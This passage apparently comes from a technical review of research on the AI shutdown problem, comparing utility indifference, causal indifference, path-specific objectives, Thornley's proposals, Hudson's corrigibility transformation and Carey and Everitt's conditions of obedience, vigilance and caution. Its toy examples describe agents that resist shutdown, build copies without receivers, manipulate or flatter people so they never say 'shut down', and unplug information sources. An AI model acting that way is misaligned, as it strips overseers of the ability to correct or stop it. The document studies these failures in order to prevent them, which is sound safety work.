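The first term of f is E[U_N | H = 1; d1], the utility the agent would have expected after "carry on", and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S after "shut down". Adding f to U_S therefore makes the agent expect the same utility after either command, so its overall expectation doesn't depend on how likely the human is to command a shutdown. In the example, doing nothing is worth 10, and blocking and provoking are each worth 9, so the robot won't give up any utility to change that probability.

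The payment doesn't weaken obedience, because it depends only on the earlier action. By the time the robot hears "shut down", the payment is fixed, so the robot has only U_S left to maximise.

Before the command, however, the robot behaves as if it were maximising U_N and believed that nobody would ever tell it to stop, so it has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose it can save 0.01 by building a copy without a receiver, and that U_S would penalise the running copy by 1,000. The penalty lowers the second term of f by 1,000, which raises f by 1,000 and cancels the penalty. The first term rises by 0.01, so the robot builds the copy. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty.

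By the same reasoning, the robot won't put any effort into repairing a cable that only carries the shutdown command. The robot rewarded for running also won't put any effort into explaining its task, because it assumes the human will tell it to carry on no matter how well informed they are. Utility indifference therefore removes this robot's reason to inform the human along with its reason to deceive them.

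Soares and colleagues also found that the agent may still want to control when the command comes. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | H = 1] is 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit to behaving destructively after every disappointing outcome, so that someone shuts it down.

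This complicates the claim that indifference removes the incentive to influence the command. In Carey and Everitt's diagram of the method, the agent optimises as if somebody had set the command to "carry on". But the formula for f conditions on *observing* "carry on", which can be evidence about the coin. The diagram and the formula agree only if the agent's earlier action can't link the command to something else it cares about.

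### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. Taylor worked out a version in 2016, now known as causal indifference, which replaces the observation with an intervention. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(H = 1)] + E[U_S | do(H = 0)].

The agent plans for two cases, one in which the command is fixed at "carry on" and one in which it is fixed at "shut down". Nothing the agent does beforehand can change the command in either case, so it gains nothing by trying to influence the human.

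Taylor's post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a way to build this without explicit counterfactuals. A hidden mechanism holds the button up in a very small share of cases, pushes it down in an equally small share, and otherwise does nothing. The agent's utility counts only cases where the mechanism acts, and in those cases pressing or guarding the button has no effect.

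Causal indifference repairs two of the failures above:

- **The coin.** Setting the command to "carry on" reveals nothing about the coin, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. If the arm costs anything at all, the agent doesn't build it.
- **The copy.** Leaving out the receiver gains 0.01 in the world where the command is "carry on" and loses 1,000 in the world where it is "shut down", with no compensation. The agent therefore includes the receiver, and it repairs the cable for the same reason.

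Causal indifference also improves obedience. Carey and Everitt show that, under their assumptions, utility indifference secures obedience only to commands the human would actually give, while causal indifference secures it for any shutdown command. Utility indifference also requires the agent to be able to obey no matter what it did earlier, whereas causal indifference requires only that some earlier action keeps obedience possible.

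Taylor identifies two remaining problems, both of which arise because the agent plans for cases that almost never happen. The first is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the human tries to command a shutdown 18 per cent of the time, and someone offers the agent a bet that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if the human tries but the command still comes out as "carry on". This happens in 18 per cent of the cases the agent counts under do(H = 1), so the bet looks profitable. In reality it almost never happens, so the agent loses its stake nearly every time.

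The second problem is more serious. If the button failed, people would try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. The agent cares about the cases where the button fails, so it has a reason to prevent this resistance, perhaps by manipulating people in advance. Telling people not to use bombs if the button fails might remove this reason, but Taylor considers that solution brittle and unrealistic.

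The objective also gives the agent no reason to keep the human well informed. In an example by Carey and Everitt, a human is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue. Manipulating the human earns the agent a small extra reward on its normal task but, as a side effect, sometimes prevents the human from saying "shut down" when they want to. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human, however small the reward, because neither takes the effect on the command into account. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had simply shut down.

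### Removing a path from the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method that includes causal indifference as a special case. The method applies to "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those whose desired state is hard to specify and through which deliberate action can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. It would be difficult, and perhaps wrong, to write a reward function for what users of a recommender system should believe, but we can try to build a system with no incentive to change their beliefs.

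The method trains the agent to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate variable. For the command, we choose a default earlier action, such as doing nothing, and work out what the human would have said after it. We then score every other action as if the human had said that. In symbols, the agent maximises the expected value of

U_{d1, H_default},

the utility if the agent takes action d1 but the command is what it would have been after the default. The arrow D1 → H is still there in the world, but it's missing from the diagram of the objective. No directed path then runs from D1 through H to the utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the command.

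Suppose again that the robot rewarded for running loses 1 unit of reward on each task it continues if it blocks commands. Under the new objective, blocking scores 0.82 × 9 = 7.38, because the objective still counts the human as saying "shut down" 18 per cent of the time. Doing nothing scores 8.2, so the robot does not block commands.

But the method also removes the good incentive. Suppose explaining the task carries a penalty of 0.5 for the robot that shares the human's goals. Explaining would raise its real expected utility from 7.6 to 8.5. Under the new objective, explaining scores 7.1 and doing nothing scores 7.6, so the robot doesn't explain. The incentive doesn't specify which way the robot would influence the command, so deleting an arrow can't remove the harmful part and keep the rest.

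Causal indifference removes the same arrow, but it makes the agent plan for both commands instead of using the one the human would have given by default. Utility indifference, as Carey and Everitt draw it, fixes the command at "carry on". Planning for both commands has a practical advantage, because trainers can produce both cases themselves by setting the command, much as Taylor's hidden mechanism does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't measure the effects their own method needs, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done after a different action.

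An agent with no incentive to affect a variable may still affect it by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the protected variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people cope with influences from many directions, but they consider proving stability an open problem.

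It's doubtful whether commands are stable in this sense. Suppose the robot can work faster and gain 0.1 per task, but the pace exhausts the human, who then gives the right command only half the time. A robot with a path-specific objective speeds up, because the exhaustion affects its utility only through the command. If it obeys the command, the human's expected utility from the tasks falls from 7.6 to 2. Human oversight depends on attention and clear information, and an agent can reduce both without intending to.

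Designers who want to prevent such drift could instead penalise the agent for moving the variable away from a baseline. Carey notes that, oddly, this penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent's objective now depends on it. He recommends the path-specific method when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation, and a penalty when they can say clearly what value the variable should have. They usually can't do this for shutdown commands, because the right command depends on the task.

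### Thornley's theorems and proposal

Elliott Thornley approaches the problem through the agent's preferences, without diagrams. As Thorstad explains, Thornley's 2024 theorems concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. These are the three options in the table of payments above, except that here interfering is free.

Thornley makes six assumptions. Five are fairly standard:

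- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
- a higher chance of a better outcome is at least as good as a lower one;
- moving probability between outcomes that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
- it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.

The sixth is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button to get there. By the first theorem, if such an agent prefers some prospect it expects with the button unpressed to some prospect it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it prefers the pressed prospect, it will reliably cause the press. This generalises the payment example, in which only a payment of exactly 10 left the robot with no reason to interfere once interfering became free. *The Law of Stop* (2026),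 a law paper, uses theorems of this kind to argue for a wider trade-off, in which qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad objects that people infer too much from the theorem. He notes that some natural responses reject the sixth assumption, since an agent might well care whether it has interfered with its overseers. Thornley could reply, as Soares and colleagues do about penalties for deception, that such an agent would still have a reason to look for methods that don't count as tampering. The objection does show that the theorem identifies which assumptions designers have to break, but doesn't prove that every capable agent will resist shutdown.

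To remove the incentive to influence the command, Thornley himself proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of the agent's operation until it shuts down. Such an agent prefers ten coins to nine over runs of equal length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. This differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer one if a coin is added to it. Thornley's agent still has no preference after a coin is added to the longer run, so designers don't have to keep a compensating reward exactly balanced as the agent's prospects change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the proposal also doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective, unlike the value-learning approach of the off-switch game.

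In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, these preferences lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. If blocking a command uses resources and changes only how long the agent is likely to run, the agent counts the lost resources but no benefit. As with causal indifference, the agent plans as if it could not control a certain fact about its future, but here that fact is the length of the run instead of the command.

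Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that an agent like this can give far too much weight to very unlikely events. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will switch the agent off this evening. One plan is worth 10 either way. The other is worth 5 if the agent is switched off and 20 if it runs until tomorrow. The second plan has an expected value of only 5.15, but an agent that gives both outcomes equal weight values it at 12.5 and chooses it. Hudson thinks such distortions can lead to poor performance or even incorrigible behaviour.

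Designers could choose better weights. With weights of 99 and 1 per cent, the agent chooses the first plan. It still gains nothing from prolonging its run, as long as its actions cannot change the weights. But somebody has to supply sensible weights for each situation, and the agent will plan badly wherever the weights are wrong.

### Holtman's safety layer

Carey and Everitt group Koen Holtman's work with the indifference methods, which use a finely tuned compensating reward. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman adds this reward as a safety layer around an agent that can pursue almost any goal and can reason about preserving its own utility function. The layer counteracts the agent's incentive to resist changes to that function. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of model worlds. He also finds that the agents have an incentive to protect its main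 parts, which partly answers the objection that indifferent agents let their shutdown mechanisms decay.

The proof covers only worlds that Holtman calls non-hostile. In other worlds, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer, and an agent whose layer has failed may resist correction like any other agent. Holtman accepts this limit and treats making an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack as a separate problem. Separating the two problems seems reasonable, since no design for the agent's incentives can guarantee that nobody will damage the agent. But people are most likely to need the button in hostile worlds, where the guarantee is weakest.

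### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's method first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without losing reward. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses whether to accept or reject any update, such as a shutdown command, that arrives through the proper channel. Suppose the robot rewarded for running can either work normally or give up 1 unit of reward to unplug its switch, which makes shutdown impossible.

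| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, reject updates | **10** | 10 |
| Work, accept updates | 8.2 | **10.1** |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot has no reason to unplug the switch, because it can reject updates without losing any reward. Whether it resists now depends only on whether it accepts or rejects updates. The transformed goal scores each action by the value it would have under the original goal *if the robot rejected updates*, then adds a small bonus (0.1 in the table) for accepting them. The robot therefore does best by working and accepting updates. It also receives this reward immediately and gives no weight to later rewards, so it loses nothing when someone shuts it down.

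Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include avoiding updates for its own sake. Until an update arrives, the transformed agent takes the same actions as an agent with the original goal and the power to reject updates, so it performs equally well. The proof assumes that the world doesn't otherwise react to which goal the agent has.

An extension covers agents that the first agent creates. An update to a new agent takes effect only if all of that agent's predecessors accept it, and each predecessor is rewarded for accepting. A penalty discourages creating agents that don't follow this rule. Hudson acknowledges that this part is more stylised, because it requires a definition of what counts as creating an agent.

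In the first of two tests in small grid worlds, an agent heading for its goal had to pass tiles that could shut it down. The designers wanted it to accept shutdown from the proper tile and disable the improper one. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second test, a fruit-picking agent received a new goal if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, though an agent with a large reward for accepting updates also did well. Hudson has not yet tested the method on language models.

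The reward depends on the agent's own estimate of how well things would go, so the agent might learn to inflate that estimate. Hudson replies that training can issue the reward after the agent chooses an action but before the action takes effect. Any tampering with its beliefs or goal then comes too late to raise the reward.

A harder objection to answer is that some ways of preventing updates may have no downside for the agent. The transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid these, so Hudson recommends building the update channel so that interfering with it always has a downside. The method also requires designers to give the agent a working veto over its shutdown and rely on training to ensure the agent never uses it. If the training fails, the agent can refuse shutdown without penalty.

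The transformation also doesn't keep the human informed. Hudson says that this has to come from the goal that designers put into the transformation. If that goal rewards the robot only for running, the transformed robot will accept every shutdown command, but it won't give up anything to tell the human that a task is harmful.

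## Conditions under which following shutdown commands protects people

An agent that accepts every shutdown command can still do harm if nobody gives the command, or if stopping the agent has become worse than letting it run. Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together ensure the command protects the human: obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience and caution apply to the agent, while vigilance applies to the human, because a command only helps if someone gives it when it is needed.

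### The formal shutdown problem

A shutdown problem is a structural causal influence model with one agent, two decisions and the path from the previous section,

D1 → H → D2 → S → U.

As before, D1 is what the agent does before the command, D2 is its decision whether to comply, and S is whether the system and any agents it has created have stopped. Other variables can lie on or off the path.

U now stands for the human's utility, whereas in the robot diagram it was what the agent maximised. The agent may pursue something else, which Carey and Everitt call R. For their chatbot, R is the length of the conversation. The three conditions concern only what the agent does and how this affects the human, so we can apply them to an agent with any objective, or one that doesn't maximise anything.

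The model uses separate variables for the decision to comply (D2) and whether the system stops (S) because deciding to comply doesn't guarantee that the system stops, as with the robot whose copy kept running.

A policy is *beneficial* if it gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Designers can set zero at whatever level they require, since adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which policies are best. The definition uses only average utility, so if the human dislikes risk, U must already reflect this.

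### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Obedience, as defined earlier, means that the agent always stops on command:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Vigilance means that the human commands shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect letting the agent continue to be worse than stopping it. If pa^H stands for everything that feeds into the command, including what the human has observed, the human is vigilant if

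E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ H = 0,

where U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if an intervention stopped the agent. Both expectations use the agent's actual policy, including how it will react to the command. The definition only counts missing commands as failures, so a human who always says "shut down" is vigilant. The agent *ensures* vigilance if, given how it behaves, the human is vigilant with probability 1.

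A vigilant human can still make mistakes. Suppose the robot's human always follows a gauge that is right 90 per cent of the time when deciding which command to give. With the usual tasks and payoffs, continuing is worth −20 on average after a "harmful" reading and about 9.3 after a "fine" reading. So this human is vigilant, even though one harmful task in ten goes ahead.

Now suppose the human can always tell whether the task is harmful, but presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. Vigilance fails whenever this human sees a harmful task and presses "carry on". An obedient robot gives an expected utility of 7.6 with either human, so vigilance isn't necessary for a good result.

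Caution means that stopping the agent would leave the human with non-negative expected utility:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt include this condition because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. But the condition applies to an average, so a cautious agent may still create a rare situation in which stopping it would be a disaster, as long as stopping it would be good enough the rest of the time.

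### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. They divide the situations the human might face into those where continuing is worse than stopping and those where it isn't. The same reasoning also works as a short proof by contradiction:

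1. Suppose that, in some situation pa^H with positive probability, the agent's policy is worse for the human than stopping the agent: E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H].
2. The human is vigilant with probability 1, so they are certain to command shutdown in this situation.
3. The agent is obedient, so it is certain to stop. Obedience has probability 1 overall and therefore can't fail in any situation that has positive probability.
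4. If the agent is certain to stop anyway, forcing it to stop changes nothing, and E[U | pa^H] = E[U_{S=0} | pa^H]. This contradicts the supposition, so there is no such situation.
5. In every situation the human might face, the policy is therefore at least as good as stopping the agent. Stopping the agent doesn't change how likely each situation is, because the human's information comes before S. Averaging over the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
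6. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Step 3 uses obedience only to commands the human would actually give. The result therefore also holds for *weakly* shutdown instructable policies, which satisfy the other two conditions but are obedient only on distribution. Obedience to every possible command matters if the human's values or behaviour might change.

The guarantee is fairly modest. A robot that always stops meets all three conditions and gives the human exactly 0. An instructable robot can also do serious harm on a particular task, as in the example of the human with the unreliable gauge.

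### What goes wrong without each condition

The chatbot example shows what happens without obedience or vigilance. Let L = 1 if the person wants the conversation and L = 0 if they don't, each with probability one half. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the person (M = 1) or not (M = 0). If it doesn't, the person says what they want, so H = L. Manipulation makes them say the opposite, so H = 1 − L. The chatbot then decides whether to continue, and S is equal to that decision. The person's utility is

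U = S × (2L − 1),

which is +1 for a wanted conversation, −1 for an unwanted one and 0 if the chatbot stops.

Under one policy, the chatbot doesn't manipulate the person and obeys their command. Half the time, the person wants to talk, says "carry on" and gets a utility of 1. The other half of the time, they say "shut down", the chatbot stops and they get 0. Their expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. We can work out the other combinations in the same way.

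| Chatbot's policy | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? | Person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, obeys | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Doesn't manipulate, does the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |

All four policies are cautious, because stopping is always worth 0. The chatbot that manipulates and obeys keeps talking to everyone who wants to leave and cuts off everyone who wants to stay. The chatbot that doesn't manipulate but does the opposite of what it is told produces the same outcomes.

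To see why caution matters, suppose the chatbot persuades the person to let it manage all their passwords and bills. Losing the chatbot would be worth −20 to the person, while keeping it is worth −5 because it wastes so much of their time. The person makes the vigilant choice and says "carry on", and the chatbot would have obeyed if they had told it to stop. But their expected utility is −5, so they would have been better off never having had the chatbot.

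The last policy in the table is disobedient but still gives the person 1/2, so the three conditions, though sufficient for a benefit, are not necessary.

### Shutdown alignment

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever it needs to, whether or not anyone has told it to. Formally,

E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ P(S = 0 | pa^H) = 1

for every situation pa^H with positive probability. This is the definition of vigilance with the agent's stopping in place of the human's command.

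The chatbot that manipulates a person into reversing their command, then does the opposite of what it is told, is shutdown aligned. It can work out what the person wants from the reversed command, and it stops if they don't want to talk. But it isn't shutdown instructable, because it continues if somebody sets the command to "shut down".

Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, since a vigilant human gives the command when it is needed and an obedient agent follows it. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial. The proof is the same as before, without the steps about the human's command.

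Carey and Everitt also prove that, under certain assumptions, a shutdown aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that the agent lets the human give a well-informed command and then follows it. The assumptions are that the agent is cautious, does not shut down in all cases, and determines by its decision whether it shuts down. It must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that, roughly, whenever the human might command shutdown or fail to be vigilant, the agent's observations cannot rule out that stopping would be better. The result does not apply to the manipulative chatbot, because it can infer L with certainty.

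Shutdown alignment is the more useful property when nobody can supervise the agent. A robot that works through the night can't rely on a sleeping human to notice a dangerous task. But the agent must then work out by itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that a value-learning agent of the CIRL type is shutdown aligned if four things are true:

- its observations tell it what the human values;
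- it controls whether it shuts down;
- it knows everything else that the human has observed;
- the human never commands shutdown when it isn't needed.

These are strong assumptions.

Shutdown instructability is preferable when the agent might be wrong about the human. Suppose the person learns to see through the chatbot's manipulation and starts saying what they want. If the chatbot doesn't notice and keeps doing the opposite of what they say, the person's expected utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2. A chatbot that obeys without manipulating them still gives them 1/2, because it doesn't need to know how manipulation would affect what they say.

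### Non-obstruction

One way to test whether people control an agent is to ask what would happen if they changed their minds. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that we want corrigible agents because they don't get in our way, even if our goals differ from what the designers expected. He called this property non-obstruction. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it, and Carey and Everitt turned the two suggestions into a theorem.

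They represent a change of mind as two interventions, g^U and g^H. The intervention g^U replaces the human's utility function, and g^H replaces the rule by which the human gives commands. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot may stop telling it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, it is still at least as good for the human as stopping the agent:

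E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

The theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that *preserve vigilance*. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before.

Suppose first that the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. Setting the command to "shut down" overrides whatever rule the human follows, and the human's utility comes after S, so neither intervention can affect obedience. The human stays vigilant by assumption. Steps 1 to 5 of the earlier proof then show that the policy is at least as good as stopping the agent.

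For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in some situation. We can change the human's rule so that they command shutdown in that situation, and give them a utility penalty whenever the agent continues after "shut down". If the penalty is large enough, the policy is worse than stopping the agent. If the human isn't vigilant in some situation, a large enough penalty for continuing there has the same effect. This argument works however rare the failure is, which is why the definitions require probability 1.

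The theorem doesn't cover changes that make the human less vigilant. This is a serious restriction, because values and attention often change together. For example, someone who grows fond of the chatbot may stop noticing what it does. The theorem does cover every possible utility function, even that of a person who cares only about one very unlikely situation, so designers who only want to protect people against plausible changes of mind could perhaps accept a weaker condition.

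Non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The chatbot that manages the person's passwords is non-obstructive because keeping it is worth −5 and losing it is worth −20.

Shutdown alignment, however, doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. When the person sees through the manipulation, they remain vigilant and only their rule for giving commands changes, but the manipulative chatbot now gives them −1/2, while stopping it would give them 0. Carey and Everitt consider this an important advantage of instructability over alignment.

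### An algorithm that enforces the conditions

The indifference methods only satisfy the three conditions under strong assumptions, such as that an agent with no stake in the command will leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt therefore propose an algorithm that imposes the conditions directly. It chooses the policy that maximises the agent's objective, E[R], subject to three constraints:

- P(C = 0) = 1, where C is 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 otherwise;
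- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1;
- E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies all three constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable.

We can apply the algorithm to the chatbot, with R = 1 if it continues and 0 if it stops. Without the constraints, the chatbot would always continue and get 1. The obedience constraint allows it only to obey or to always stop. The vigilance constraint then excludes combining manipulation with obedience. Of the remaining policies, obeying without manipulating the person has the highest expected R, 1/2, so the algorithm selects it.

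To apply the constraints, the algorithm needs three estimates for every policy it considers: how likely the human is to be vigilant, how likely the system is to stop if commanded to shut down, and how well off the human would be if it stopped. The estimates for vigilance and caution both depend on the human's utility function, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge is a difficulty. If the designers knew this function, they could build an agent that maximised it and would have much less need for commands. If they got the function wrong, the constraints would be wrong too, and corrigibility is supposed to protect people from this kind of error.

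Suppose the chatbot can also flatter people so skilfully that everyone says "carry on". With the right utility function, the vigilance constraint excludes this policy, because people who don't want the conversation fail to stop it. But if the algorithm is run on the false assumption that everyone enjoys talking to a flattering chatbot, the policy satisfies the constraint. The algorithm then selects it because it gives the chatbot a utility of 1, and the person's real expected utility falls from 1/2 to 0.

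The obedience constraint doesn't depend on the utility function, so this mistake doesn't affect it. If a friend takes the phone and types "shut down", the chatbot still stops. But checking obedience requires a definition of shutdown, and Carey and Everitt note that researchers have given little attention to how to define it.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the other two conditions, vigilance and caution, without full knowledge of what the human values. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. For caution, existing methods reward agents for actions whose effects are small or easy to reverse. Nobody has shown that these methods can ensure vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some of them to fall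 short. They don't specify how close the approximation needs to be.

### How the conditions compare with corrigibility

Soares and colleagues' informal definition of corrigibility has four requirements. Shutdown instructability covers three of them, at least as far as shutdown is concerned:

- The agent must tolerate or assist shutdown, because obedience requires it to stop on command. The conditions say nothing about other corrections, such as changes to its goals.
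- The shutdown mechanism must work, because the command has to lead to S = 0.
- Any agents it creates must stop too, because S includes them.

The remaining requirement, that the agent must not manipulate or deceive people, is only partly covered. Carey and Everitt point out that an instructable agent can still influence someone's mood, preferences or decisions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. It might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure benefits them more than the manipulation harms them, a vigilant human would let the agent continue. The agent might even manipulate people into being vigilant.

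Carey and Everitt argue that an instructable agent can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This claim seems too strong, because vigilance depends on what the human knows. If the robot unplugs the gauge, the human knows only that one task in ten is harmful, so continuing has an expected utility of 4 and "carry on" is a vigilant command. The robot would obey a shutdown command, and stopping would have a utility of 0, so the robot meets all three conditions. But it has avoided every shutdown command and reduced the human's expected utility from 7.6 to 4.

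The benefit theorem still holds, because 4 is more than 0. To exclude such cases, designers could define vigilance by what the human would have known if the agent hadn't interfered, but they would then need a way to model that knowledge.

Another difference is that shutdown instructability depends only on the agent's behaviour and its consequences, while corrigibility also depends on the agent's intentions. This makes instructability easier to test, because a tester doesn't need to inspect the agent's internals or assume that it maximises utility. But an agent that wants to deceive its overseers and lacks the opportunity can still pass the test.

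Whether an agent is instructable also depends on the human using it. The same chatbot may be instructable with an adult who ends conversations they don't enjoy, but not with a child who keeps saying "carry on" while growing increasingly unhappy. A developer who has tested a system with trained operators therefore can't assume it will be instructable with the public.

### Ranking obedience above the task

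Aran Nayebi objects that this approach presupposes an explicit baseline of human utility. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's utility, and caution also needs a zero point. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he instead gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. defer to human commands;
2. keep the off switch accessible;
3. tell the truth;
4. keep its impact on the world low;
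5. perform its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights so far apart that no gain on a lower-priority objective can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

Nayebi puts an upper limit on the task reward, which makes it easier to set a large enough penalty for disobedience. If disobeying loses at least 1 point of deference, and the lower objectives together can add at most 20 points after weighting, any weight above 20 on deference is enough. The agent also has less reason to prevent the shutdown command, since keeping the switch accessible and telling the truth both outrank its task.

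Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, where the human and the agent know different things. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent learns each objective with small error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates any of the safety properties stays below a bound, and people still benefit overall.

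The extended result depends on how accurate the learned objectives are. The average error can be small even if the agent makes its worst mistakes in the rare situations where shutdown matters most. Nayebi also proves that, if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. It is possible to check whether a violation will occur within a fixed period.

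Putting deference first can also make the agent less useful. In the earlier example of deleting files, an assistant that does this would presumably always wait, even though the human would do better if it sometimes acted without asking. Accepting this loss may be reasonable if the designers don't fully trust the payoffs.

Nayebi's objection is strong against the constrained algorithm, which can't run without an estimate of human utility. Carey and Everitt themselves say that an algorithm with this requirement wouldn't be a satisfactory solution. The objection is weaker against the benefit theorem, which holds for any human utility function, even if the designers don't know it. Any claim that an agent benefits people, including Nayebi's claim about his own agents, also needs some measure of benefit.

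Carey says his thesis aims to find specifications for controllable AI, which researchers could use to design systems or to judge whether controllable AI is possible. On this view, the three conditions are a standard for judging designs, including ranked objectives. Ranked objectives don't automatically meet the standard, because none of the five makes the human pay attention. An agent could defer to every command, protect its off switch and report truthfully that its next task is dangerous, and people would still come to harm if nobody read the report.

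## What the analysis assumes about the agent and the diagram

The incentive tests apply to a diagram drawn by a modeler, usually with one agent and one decision, and to policies that are optimal in the resulting model. If one of these assumptions fails, an agent may have an incentive that the diagram rules out, or lack one that the diagram suggests.

### More than one decision

The graphical test for response incentives is complete only for diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues consider a single decision enough to model supervised learning and agents that choose a whole policy in advance. Analysts can also reduce a problem with several decisions to a single decision by fixing the rules for all the others, but the result depends on which rules they fix.

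Suppose the robot has two parts with the same objective. A receiver gets the command and sends a message, 0 or 1, to a controller, which sees only the message and decides whether to continue. With the usual tasks and a human who is right 90 per cent of the time, the two parts do best if the receiver passes on the command and the controller obeys it, which is worth 7.6. But if the receiver always sends 1, the message carries no information, so the controller always continues, which is worth 4. The robot then ignores every command, and neither part can do better by changing its rule alone, since the controller would ignore a different message too.

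In Carey's classification of incentives, the controller has a response incentive on the command under every optimal policy, but not under some suboptimal ones. An analyst who fixed the receiver's rule at "always send 1" would therefore conclude that the controller has no reason to respond.

Carey also reviews extensions of the test for useful observations. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved a test complete for *soluble* diagrams, in which later decisions have access to all the important information from earlier ones. The diagram of the receiver and controller isn't soluble, because the controller doesn't know what the receiver heard. A 2020 test by Lee and Bareinboim covers diagrams that aren't soluble, but when Carey finished his thesis in 2024, nobody knew whether it was complete. He and two co-authors proved that one of its conditions is necessary. In their simplest example, which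 resembles the receiver and controller, a second decision has to match a coin toss that is observed only at the first. It matches every time if the first decision is observed, and half the time if it isn't.

The test's other conditions are harder to settle because an agent can store information in its earlier decisions. Suppose designers disconnect the command from the robot's last decision. If the robot always moves to the left of the room after "shut down" and to the right after "carry on", it can still work out the command from its position. Because of such workarounds, an observation can be unnecessary even when no known test shows that it is. When the test rules out an incentive, the result is therefore reliable, but in an insoluble diagram, an incentive it doesn't rule out may still be impossible.

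The diagrams also treat the human as part of the environment. Carey points out that another player who observes an agent's policy and responds to it can create routes of influence that the original graph doesn't show. In the robot diagram, no arrow runs from the decision to the command, so the robot has no incentive to influence the command. But suppose the robot takes an hour to restart after every shutdown, so the human learns to press the button less often. The robot's policy then affects future commands, even though each decision comes too late to affect the command for its own task.

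### Where the agent begins and ends

The result can also depend on which part of a system we call the agent. Carey gives an example he credits to Paul Christiano. A reinforcement learner sees a state and chooses an action. The action affects the next state, which determines the reward. The learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the expected reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate.

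If we treat the whole learner as the agent, the path from its decision to its reward runs through the next state, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. We could instead treat only the part of the same physical system that looks up the estimates as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate itself, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action. No path to this utility runs through the next state, so the incentive disappears and any influence on the next state counts as a side effect.

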